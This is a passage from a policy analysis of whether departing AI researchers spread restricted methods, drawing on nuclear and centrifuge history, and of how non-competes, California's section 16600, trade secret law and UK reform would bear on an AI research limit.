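Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, gives several reasons why an expert's knowledge may never be written down. The expert may be hiding a trick, or a journal may lack the space for it. The expert may not think to mention a detail that the learner does not know to ask about. Some things can only be demonstrated. The expert may have a habit they have never noticed, and a visitor may copy it without either of them realising that it matters. People can also do some things, such as speak their own language correctly, without knowing how they do them.

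His main example is a measurement that Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat. A group at Moscow State University had found that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an exceptionally long time, which is useful in a gravitational-wave detector. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia all measured much shorter times. The Russians' skill was in hanging the crystal so that almost no energy escaped through its support, and one of their tricks was to use a silk thread greased with pig fat.

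In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced the result. The Glasgow team tried 20 arrangements of the support over three weeks and failed again, though the colleague later found that he had left them an inferior crystal. He returned with another crystal in the summer of 1999, and the group succeeded after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

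The Glasgow physicists kept trying because a few days in Moscow had convinced them that the Russian results were real. A departing AI researcher can bring the same confidence to a startup. A researcher who has seen a method work at their old employer has good reason to persist through months of failure, while a team that has only heard a rumour might give up.

### Copying the bomb from documents and from memory

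In a 1995 study, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. They argued that if designers stopped work for two generations, the documents would survive but the tacit knowledge might not, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it. The study became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said they relied on judgement to decide which parts of their computer models they could trust. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried and failed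 to put everything he knew into a classified textbook. The interviewees had a reason to exaggerate the importance of judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that their judgement depended on testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

The Soviet and British atomic bomb programmes both began by trying to copy an American design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it, but the Soviet team had nobody who had worked on the original. Britain had more than 20 people who had been at Los Alamos, but the written records stayed in America, so some of them helped compile a manual from memory.

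| Programme | Start and first test | Years | Help from an earlier bomb design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | Detailed stolen description |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | More than 20 Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | None on record |
| China | about 1955–1964 | 9 | Fragments that Soviet advisers left behind |

The chronology does not show that experienced people save much time. Britain had veterans of the American design team and took as long as France, which had none. But the comparison is rough, because the countries differed in money and urgency, and each had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also concede that the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first test, which counts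 against the view that local skill is essential.

Their stronger evidence is the amount of work each team had to repeat. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design effort, recalled that his staff had to redo all the calculations and experiments even though they had Fuchs's material. The British veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none had worked on everything, and they knew little about handling plutonium. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone.

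Of these cases, the British one is closest to a group of researchers resigning from an AI developer. Each researcher has seen only part of a large organisation's work, and the group lacks knowledge of the parts that none of its members worked on. When colleagues from different teams leave together, they know more of the organisation's work between them, so a startup that hires a group may gain more than several startups that hire one person each.

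MacKenzie and Spinardi also describe how the knowledge that a task is feasible spread without personal contact. The Soviet Union moved from a modest research effort to a full programme after the American bombs showed that such a weapon could work. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build one. Later teams could also concentrate on one material and one design, because they knew both had succeeded elsewhere.

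### Zippe's memory and Khan's blueprints

One person's memory did carry gas centrifuge technology across a border. The machine spins uranium in gas form fast enough to separate the lighter atoms used in reactors and bombs from the heavier ones. American scientists abandoned it during the Second World War because their centrifuges kept breaking. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, then helped the Soviet Union develop a short and much simpler version.

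After Zippe's release, the United States Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in 1957 to describe the Soviet work. The next year it recruited him to reproduce the Soviet centrifuge at the University of Virginia, according to the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012). The Nuclear Museum recounts that he built it largely from memory and had significant results by 1960. The commission then paid Union Carbide to develop the design further. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people could make every component and had run a set of linked centrifuges at 80% efficiency.

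In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani technologist, stole blueprints from the Dutch plant of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment consortium. He also knew which companies supplied the parts. Within a few years Pakistan had bought equipment from several suppliers and set up a secret enrichment plant. In the 1990s Khan passed the technology on to Iran and North Korea.

Governments had several chances to stop Khan, since guards could have caught him copying blueprints and officials could have blocked the purchases. The United States and its allies did try to slow Pakistan's programme, but the National Security Archive calls the attempt half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. Zippe, however, had no papers to confiscate, so the Soviet Union could have stopped his knowledge from leaving the country only by refusing to let him go.

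The two men also supplied very different recipients. Zippe worked in a country with advanced laboratories and engineers who could build on a simple design. Pakistan had less industry, so detailed drawings and a list of suppliers probably made up for some of what its workshops lacked. A researcher who joins a well-funded AI startup is in a similar position to Zippe, with expert colleagues who may need only a few hints. A laboratory with little experience would get much more out of stolen files.

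### Kemp's challenge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, doubts that scarce know-how keeps states from building centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries built it with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Existing controls would not have prevented the past cases, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp.

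American officials had received a similar assessment in 1960. A secret study by Union Carbide estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce bomb material with centrifuges. An intermediate country would need about six and a half years, and one with little industry would need about eight with outside help, only three more than the highly industrial country.

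Kemp's explanation is that the centrifuge of the 1960s has not become harder to make, while ordinary machine tools, textbooks and engineers have become better and more common. Dennis gives an example from biology. The polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, at first worked only for a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, so a user now only needs to learn how to run it.

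Iraq's nuclear programme shows that buying equipment does not always replace skilled people. Iraq had money, a thorough collection of published research and many specialised machines from Western companies, but after some 15 years of work it had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of experienced staff as well as the Israeli air raid that disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981. They were writing about a whole weapons programme and Kemp about one machine, so the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Dennis takes a position between them, arguing that a country without the tacit knowledge will fail more often, spend more and take longer, but that the lack of it is unlikely to stop a determined programme.

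Which account suits AI depends on what a government wants to prevent. If it fears a particular level of ability, Kemp's centrifuge is the better comparison, because that level stays fixed while chips, software and public knowledge improve, and departing staff only help others reach it sooner. If the government cares about which company or country leads, the level needed to lead keeps rising. Know-how about the newest methods can then stay scarce for as long as people keep inventing new ones, so each departure matters more.

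### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI methods are easier to copy than lasers or bombs. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy by impersonal means. Most products of AI research are explicit because they are code. A program that trains a model records every setting, including the equivalent of the wire's length, and will do much the same thing on another company's chips. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure.

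An AI team that lacks the code can also relearn the skill faster than nuclear weapons designers could. Those designers had few chances to test their judgement because each nuclear test was expensive and politically sensitive. An AI researcher can often test an idea in a small model and score the result within days. Many such tests fit on a single server, so a group that starts with the wrong settings can try others.

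Industry practitioners told Scher that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly to large models. Only larger, more expensive tests reveal which ones. Someone who has seen dozens of methods succeed or fail at full scale can make better guesses about the next one. This ability is close to what the weapons designers called judgement, and few organisations can afford the experiments that produce it. Scher estimates that the people relevant to frontier AI development number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

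The spread of reasoning models is a useful test of how far methods travel without staff moving. OpenAI published very little about how it trained o1, which it previewed in September 2024. It did disclose in its announcement that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and that results improved with more compute in both training and answering. It hid the model's full reasoning from users.

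DeepSeek, which had recruited mostly from Chinese universities, previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released the finished version, R1, which came close to o1 in mathematics and coding. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training method and two approaches that did not work, so anyone could read about failures that a rival might otherwise have had to learn about from a recruit. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of computing.

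Four months is not a reliable estimate of how long such a secret lasts. DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, and it already had a strong general model to build on and more chips than most startups. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, which would be another way for knowledge to spread without researchers leaving. Still, as with the bomb, competitors learned from the public demonstration that the approach worked and roughly where to look.

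It is hard to isolate what departing staff contribute, because American developers hire from one another so often. When two of them adopt similar methods, an outsider can rarely tell whether the idea came from a recruit or a paper, or whether both teams thought of it independently. The contribution was clearer in physics in the 1930s. The Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without someone from Berkeley. Dennis recounts that when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

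The AI evidence suggests that departing staff matter most for spreading unannounced methods and methods whose value can be shown only through expensive experiments. An actor-based rule would leave many methods of both kinds inside licensed developers. Researchers would have stopped projects halfway, with promising results unpublished. If such a project needed only small experiments, a former team member could restart it almost at once.

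### When AI agents do the research

Much of this assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In September 2026 OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own work. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged companies to slow down and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages do not measure the share of OpenAI's research that agents do.

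Monitoring a training run used to be a good example of tacit knowledge, because engineers learned from experience which sudden jumps in the error were harmless and which meant stopping the run. If an agent can usually do this, a startup no longer needs to hire someone who spent years learning it, much as a laboratory that buys a DNA-copying machine no longer needs someone skilled at copying DNA by hand. Choosing which questions to study is a different skill, and a four-hour task does not test it. Departing researchers with good ideas about what to try may therefore matter most, while knowing how to keep large experiments running may become less valuable.

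Automation also moves knowledge from people's heads into files. Someone has to write the agent's instructions, and the agent records what it tried and how each experiment ended. A researcher who supervised hundreds of these experiments may remember only a few, but the logs contain them all. Researchers who leave without copying files would therefore take a smaller share of their employer's knowledge with them. Someone with access to the logs could steal more than any person could remember, though the employer would have a better chance of catching the theft.

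Replacing human skill with agents costs money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If all 43 people on Discovery Loop's founding team used as much, the company would spend about $26 million a year, roughly 2% of its seed round. A university group of five would need $3 million a year, more than most groups can raise for agents. Automation therefore helps a rich startup continue restricted research more than it helps a professor.

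A leaver also loses access to the old employer's unreleased models and has to rely on those that developers sell or give away, which gives a government another point of control. Scher suggests that AI providers could screen users' requests and flag restricted research, as many already do for other forbidden uses. Under an actor-based rule the startup's research would be legal, so the licence would have to forbid licensed developers from selling help with it. Users could disguise their requests or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own chips without a provider watching. The effect of screening would depend on how far open-weight models lagged behind those that licensed developers sell.

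## Non-competes, trade secrets and the California ban

A startup that wants a licensed developer's unpublished methods can try to hire someone who remembers them. Companies have long tried to keep rivals from gaining knowledge this way, using contract terms and, when those fail, trade secret lawsuits. A government trying to slow displacement would probably look to the same tools first, but employers use them to protect a business from its competitors, not to prevent a kind of research altogether. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, also voids the most direct of these tools, the non-compete.

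### What each contract term forbids

| Term | What it forbids | What a departing researcher may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compete | Joining or founding a competitor for a set time | Work outside the employer's market, which usually includes a university |
| Garden leave | Working for anyone else while the old employer keeps paying | Read, think and make plans |
| Non-solicitation term | Approaching the old employer's staff or customers for a set time | Join or found any company |
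| Confidentiality term | Disclosing or using the old employer's confidential information | Take any job, and do the same research without that information |

Employers often combine garden leave, non-competes and non-solicitation terms. In Britain, garden leave usually covers some or all of the notice period, so the researcher is still an employee and an actor-based rule would still apply. A non-compete starts when the job ends, which is also when the licence stops binding the researcher. A non-solicitation term matters most when a whole team might leave, as when four former DeepMind colleagues joined David Silver's startup. It cannot stop colleagues from following a founder on their own initiative.

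Some contracts also restrict criticism. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that DeepMind researchers are protesting against clauses that ban them from criticising the company for life. Google has changed its contracts for new staff and says it does not apply the restriction to people who have left, but the researchers want it to change the old contracts too. These clauses don't keep research inside a company, but they could make a research limit harder to enforce, because former employees are among the few people who would know about a breach.

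### Section 16600 and the Edwards case

California has voided non-competes since 1872. The rule is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code*, voids any contract to the extent that it keeps someone out of a lawful profession, trade or business. Courts in most other states consider whether a non-compete is reasonable in length and scope, but California courts do so only if one of a few exceptions applies.

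The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. His contract let him join any rival, but for 18 months after leaving he could not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, and for a year he could not solicit any client of his office. When Andersen sold part of its tax practice in 2002, it offered to release staff from these terms if they gave up their claims against the firm. Edwards refused to sign and lost both his job at Andersen and his offer from the buyer. Federal courts had been allowing non-competes in California if they were narrow enough to leave most of a profession open. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception and held Andersen's restrictions on client work void.

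A narrow non-compete therefore fails in California just as a broad one does, even if it bars a researcher only from efficiency research and only for six months. According to Seyfarth, a law firm that publishes a guide to Californian employment law, courts in some states will rewrite an excessive non-compete, but California's refuse, even when the contract provides for it.

California's ban also covers indirect restraints. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court struck down a term that ended a retired employee's pension if he worked for a competitor. That decision would make it risky for an AI developer to cancel a departing employee's earned shares for joining a competitor. In a 2010 case cited in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a court allowed a woman to sue her new employer for firing her out of respect for a non-compete she had signed with her old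 one. Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California* describes a federal appeals court ruling that section 16600 could apply to a doctor's legal settlement, because the statute covers contracts of every kind and does not mention competition.

The legislature strengthened the ban with two laws that took effect on 1 January 2024. One wrote the Edwards ruling into section 16600, which voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", as quoted in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The other added section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract. According to CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited*, employers had until 14 February 2024 to tell staff employed since the start of 2022 that any such terms were void. These rules matter because a non-compete that no court would enforce can still keep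 an employee from leaving if the employee believes it is binding.

The main exception, in section 16601, covers the sale of a business. According to Terms.Law's *Non-Competes Are Generally Void in California*, someone who sells a business or its goodwill may agree not to run a similar one in the same area while the buyer continues to trade there. The sale must be genuine, and the seller must receive real payment. Two similar exceptions cover partners and members of limited liability companies. A developer that bought a spinout could therefore bind the founders who sold it, but it could not easily bind an ordinary researcher by giving them shares and buying them back. In 1984, a California appeal court treated a similar arrangement as a sham, in a case where a medical group had required a doctor to buy 9% of its stock. Deals in which a developer hires a startup's team and licenses its technology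 without buying the company are harder to classify.

California employers still have some control while a person works for them. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, says that section 16600 leaves an employee's duties during employment intact, so a researcher cannot spend the working day building a competitor. Fixed-term contracts also have some force. Seyfarth describes an appeal court decision that upheld an injunction against a company that had solicited another's fixed-term staff. Non-solicitation terms are weaker. Seyfarth's 2023 guide cites decisions that allow them only to protect trade secrets or other confidential information, and in 2018 an appeal court voided a term that stopped recruiters from soliciting their former colleagues.

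### Contracts signed outside California

DeepMind is based in London, where courts may enforce a non-compete. According to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*, a non-compete is unenforceable under English law unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and area. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some British staff to non-competes of six months and some senior researchers to 12, and that it paid some of them while they waited. Google said it used non-competes selectively. In March 2025, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff regularly asked him how to escape their non-competes. Some staff were reportedly considering a move to California.

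Section 16600.5, which also took effect in January 2024, determines whether the move would free them. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a void non-compete is unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, even if the employee worked outside California. The employee can sue for damages and, according to LegalFina's *Section § 16600*, recover legal costs if they win.

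A state can tell its own courts to ignore a contract, but not courts in other states. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had signed a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law. In February 2024 he moved to Los Angeles to work for a rival, Fanatics, and argued that California law now protected him. A federal judge in Massachusetts disagreed and barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. The appeals court upheld the order that September and declined to make an exception for California. A year after section 16600.5 took effect, Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* found several federal decisions on it, but none from a California appeals court.

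The DeepMind researcher's position would be similar, with English law in place of Massachusetts law. A Californian judge would probably refuse to enforce the non-compete, but an English judge might still order the researcher to obey it, which would matter if the researcher owned a home in Britain or hoped to return. The new employer would also have to decide whether a few months of early work justified a lawsuit in two countries. Moving to California probably improves the researcher's bargaining position with DeepMind more reliably than it cancels the non-compete.

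People who already live in California have firmer protection. Section 925 of the state's Labor Code limits an employer's power to make them litigate outside California or under another state's law. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the main loophole is that this protection does not apply if a lawyer represented the employee in negotiating the contract. Few workers have one, but a researcher negotiating a multimillion-dollar pay package may well. Section 16600.5 may close the loophole inside California, though the Hermalyn case shows why an employer would still try to sue elsewhere.

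### What trade secret law can stop

An employer without an enforceable non-compete can still sue over trade secrets, and such suits have sometimes kept people out of new jobs. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's Californian business unit and knew the company's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. In 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, which made the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. A federal court barred him from starting work there until the following May, and the appeals court upheld the order in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). Applying Illinois law, the appeals court reasoned that Redmond could not make decisions about Quaker's drinks without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. His lack of candour with PepsiCo about the new job also counted against him.

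Lawyers call this theory inevitable disclosure. It is the closest trade secret law comes to covering knowledge in a person's head, because the employer need not show that anyone copied a file or intended to reveal a secret. A licensed developer could make a similar argument about a researcher who remembers which methods failed at full scale, because the researcher cannot ignore those memories when choosing experiments at a startup.

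A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive, had left Schlage for another lock manufacturer that also sold to Home Depot. The court held that the theory would give the employer an after-the-fact non-compete that the employee had never agreed to and that section 16600 would have voided if he had. Schlage could still sue if Whyte took or used its secrets, but it could not keep him from the job just because of what he knew.

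Congress took a similar position in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies bring trade secret claims in federal court. A judge can issue an order against threatened misuse of a secret, but the order may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work, so a company cannot use the act to get around section 16600. But the act leaves state trade secret law in place, so a claim like PepsiCo's remains possible in Illinois.

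A former employer has a stronger trade secret case when a departing employee has copied files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and co-founded a startup, which Uber then bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber and received shares worth about $245 million in a settlement. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, though President Trump pardoned him. The files gave Waymo specific evidence to put before a court, which an employer does not have when a researcher leaves with only what they remember.

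### xAI v. OpenAI

A dispute between two frontier developers shows how much an employer has to allege. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. xAI claimed that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to take confidential information, including source code. xAI was also suing one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, in a separate case.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports that she also found no factual allegation that the eight used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

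xAI's revised complaint concentrated on Li. It argued that OpenAI wanted information about the development of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and about advanced training techniques. On 15 June Lin dismissed it again. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports. Konduparty (2026) adds that she considered questions about a candidate's past work a routine part of hiring, and that OpenAI said Li had never worked for it. This time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she did not let xAI amend its complaint.

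Lin was ruling on whether xAI's allegations could support a case, and did not decide what any of the engineers had taken. The two rulings concern OpenAI's liability, and a former employee who copied files can still be personally liable. The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, summarised the February decision as drawing a line between recruiting a rival's staff and taking its secrets. Under the rulings, an employer has to connect the new company to the theft or use of particular secrets, which is difficult because most of the evidence is inside that company.

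A candidate can easily reveal a short secret in a job interview. The interviewer asks what the candidate worked on, the candidate mentions which approach turned out to scale, and both may see this as an ordinary conversation about experience. If the researcher founds a startup instead, there is no interview and no second company to question.

### Reform in Washington and London

Non-compete policy in both countries has aimed to make changing jobs easier. In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide. A Texas federal court blocked it that August, before it took effect, because Congress had not given the commission the power to make it. In September 2025 the commission, under a new chair, voted 3–1 to drop its appeal (Brightmine, *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC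 Continues Enforcement*). It formally removed the rule on 12 February 2026 (PolicyRisk, *FTC Scraps Non-Compete Ban*, 2026).

The FTC now challenges individual employers' non-competes through investigations and settlements, as McDermott's *The FTC's strategy on noncompetes* describes. Otherwise state law decides, and it varies widely. A 2025 Florida law allows non-competes of up to four years for some highly paid staff. A national research limit that relied on non-competes would therefore be strict in Florida but have no effect in California, where most of the people it needed to restrain are.

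Britain has gone further in announcing reform but has not yet decided what it will be. In a November 2025 working paper, the government estimated that about 5 million employees in Great Britain had a non-compete, typically for around six months. It asked for views on banning non-competes, limiting their length, or banning them below a salary threshold. White & Case's *UK government launches consultation on options for reform of non-compete clauses* adds that the threshold could be £125,140 and that the government might combine the ban with a three-month limit for people who earn more. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, supported such a combination, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026).

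Senior researchers at DeepMind presumably earn well above £125,140, so a ban covering only people who earn less than that would not affect their non-competes, but a three-month limit would cut a 12-month term to three months.

In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to *Britain plans to scrap the non-compete rules that angered AI startups* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian). On 9 October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate so that non-competes would no longer be a barrier to hiring for promising startups and growing companies. He called them a "drag on innovation" but gave neither the scope of the law nor a timetable, according to *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*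 (Ingham, 2026). Financial and consulting lobby groups want him to adjust the rules instead of abolishing the clauses.

The barristers' chambers 11KBW commented that the government clearly intended to do something but that nobody yet knew what (Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The Budget later that month did little to clarify the government's plans, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Even a complete ban might change less than the founders hope because, as Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, firms would turn to longer garden leave. The government has said it will also look at long notice periods, which would make that substitution harder.

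A British research limit would thus work against government policy. Ministers want researchers to leave large companies and start new ones, and the promised law is meant to help startups in particular. An actor-based rule would leave those startups free to do restricted research.

### Why non-competes suit a research limit badly

An employer can waive a non-compete. Andersen offered to release staff from its restrictions if they gave up their claims. A licensed developer might similarly release a departing team in return for shares in their startup. Google or its parent already holds shares in companies founded by former staff. A regulator would normally have no right to enforce the non-compete unless it was a party to the contract.

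Even if the licence required developers to enforce every non-compete, an English court would still ask what legitimate business interest the term protected. Keeping confidential information from a rival is such an interest. Slowing a field of research for the public's benefit is a government's interest, and the developer might struggle to claim it as its own, particularly if the licence had closed the part of the business where the researcher worked.

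Non-competes also restrict the wrong moves. Most of the people who recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, where a licence would presumably still bind them, so enforcing a research limit would not require stopping them. An ordinary non-compete would delay nearly all of them because those companies are DeepMind's closest competitors. It would usually not delay a researcher who moved to a university and published the forbidden methods, since a university does not compete with DeepMind for customers.

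Non-competes also delay research only temporarily. In the high case from the earlier calculation, research outside licensed developers continues at about 30% of the original level, and efficiency improves 5.2-fold in five years. If everyone who is going to leave does so on the first day, and non-competes keep all of them idle for 12 months, the five-year gain falls to 3 to the power (0.3 × 4), or about 3.7-fold. With six-month terms it is 4.4-fold. That would be a useful delay, but the calculation assumes that no employer waives the term and that non-competes cover moves to universities as well as startups.

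Employers can accept a short delay before a departing researcher competes with them because their secrets soon become outdated. A researcher who sits out a year in a fast-moving field returns with last year's methods, which rivals have since improved on. A research limit would weaken this effect. If all the licensed developers stopped efficiency research on the same day, the methods their staff remembered would stay close to the best available for longer, so a year's wait would set a spinout back less than it does today.

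Trade secret law avoids some of these problems, since it applies wherever the researcher goes and has no fixed end date. But it protects only particular information, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly allows others to derive the same information independently. A former employee who invents a new training method at a startup, without using the old employer's secrets, is not liable under trade secret law, even if the licence was meant to prevent that method. Protection also ends once a secret becomes generally known, so an employer cannot use trade secret law to stop the spread of a method that someone else has published.

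A research limit might even make an employer less careful to protect its secrets. Unfinished efficiency research could still qualify as a trade secret after the licence stopped it, because the law counts the information's value to others who could use it. But the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a company has less reason to pay for lawyers and security to guard work it can no longer use. Regulators could make secrecy a condition of the licence, though they would then have to check that companies complied.

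### A bar imposed by statute

Section 16600 voids contracts, so its wording would not reach a law that directly barred former employees of licensed developers from restricted research for two years. The section also protects only a "lawful" profession, trade or business, and research that a valid statute forbade to these people would no longer be lawful for them. California bars many former state officials from paid lobbying of their old agencies for a year, and section 16600 does not prevent this.

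A statutory bar could fit a research limit much better than a non-compete. The employer could not waive it. The legislature could define it by the work instead of by the competitor, so that it covered a startup or a university but allowed a move from OpenAI to Anthropic. It would also apply to people who had never signed anything. But the rule would bind individuals in their next jobs, which makes it partly a content-based rule for anyone who has worked at a licensed developer. Governments have imposed such waiting periods mainly on their own former staff, and applying one to private researchers would raise constitutional questions.

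A licence that requires developers to put non-competes into their employment contracts falls between the two. The non-competes would still be contracts, even though a regulator had demanded them. If California issued the licences, its legislature could add an exception, because section 16600 is an ordinary statute. If a federal agency issued them, a developer in San Francisco would be required to include a term that section 16600.1 makes unlawful. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress could override the Californian ban for these employees.

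A federal law limiting AI research would need to be clear if it were meant to override state law on non-competes. Mondaq's *FTC Walks Away From Rulemaking But Not the Fight on Non-Competes* notes that the FTC's non-compete rule would have overridden less strict state laws. The rule failed because a court found that the agency lacked authority to make it. A licensing agency with vague powers over "safety" would face the same challenge if it tried to rewrite employment contracts.

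An older case, *Merrill Lynch v. Ware* (1973), points in the same direction. A broker left the investment firm Merrill Lynch for a competitor, and the firm cancelled his profit-sharing benefits. He sued in California, where courts treated such a forfeiture as void under section 16600. Merrill Lynch argued that a New York Stock Exchange rule required him to arbitrate, and that the rule took priority because federal law gave the exchange its regulatory role. The US Supreme Court sided with the broker, finding that federal securities regulation could work without the exchange's rule displacing California's protections. Developers or regulators that relied on a general federal scheme that didn't expressly address employment might lose for a similar reason.

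Overriding state AI laws in general, as the Senate negotiators' draft would, would also not be enough to displace California's ban on non-competes. Section 16600 is an employment rule that predates computers, and a court could easily conclude that a clause about AI regulation did not cover it. A federal licensing law that depended on non-competes would have to name the California ban, or at least refer to state laws on restraints of employment, but one that barred the research directly would not.

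## What non-competes do to job moves, startups and migration

Making non-competes part of a research limit would bring Congress into conflict with California, which bans them, so it matters how much they change what people do. Comparing states that enforce them with states that don't gives only a rough answer, because the states differ in many other ways. Economists get better evidence when one state suddenly changes its law and similar states keep theirs.

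### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905 with a statute much like California's. An antitrust reform repealed the ban in March 1985, along with a batch of older laws. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis of the reform. A Michigan lawyer told them, "We backed our way into it." In 1987 the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable but did not restore the ban.

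Michigan's change was accidental, not a response to how often people changed jobs, so it is a good test of how non-competes affect job moves. Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that restricted non-competes throughout. A patent names its inventor and usually the inventor's employer, so successive patents with different owners suggest a change of job. The researchers compared the change in Michigan's rate of job moves with the change in the other ten states.

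The version published in 2009 estimated that job moves fell by about 8%, according to Marx's later review of the evidence, *Science Policy Research Report*. The fall was about twice as large for inventors whose skills were specific to one firm or one narrow field. The 2008 draft had estimated a fall of 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the estimate depends a good deal on method.

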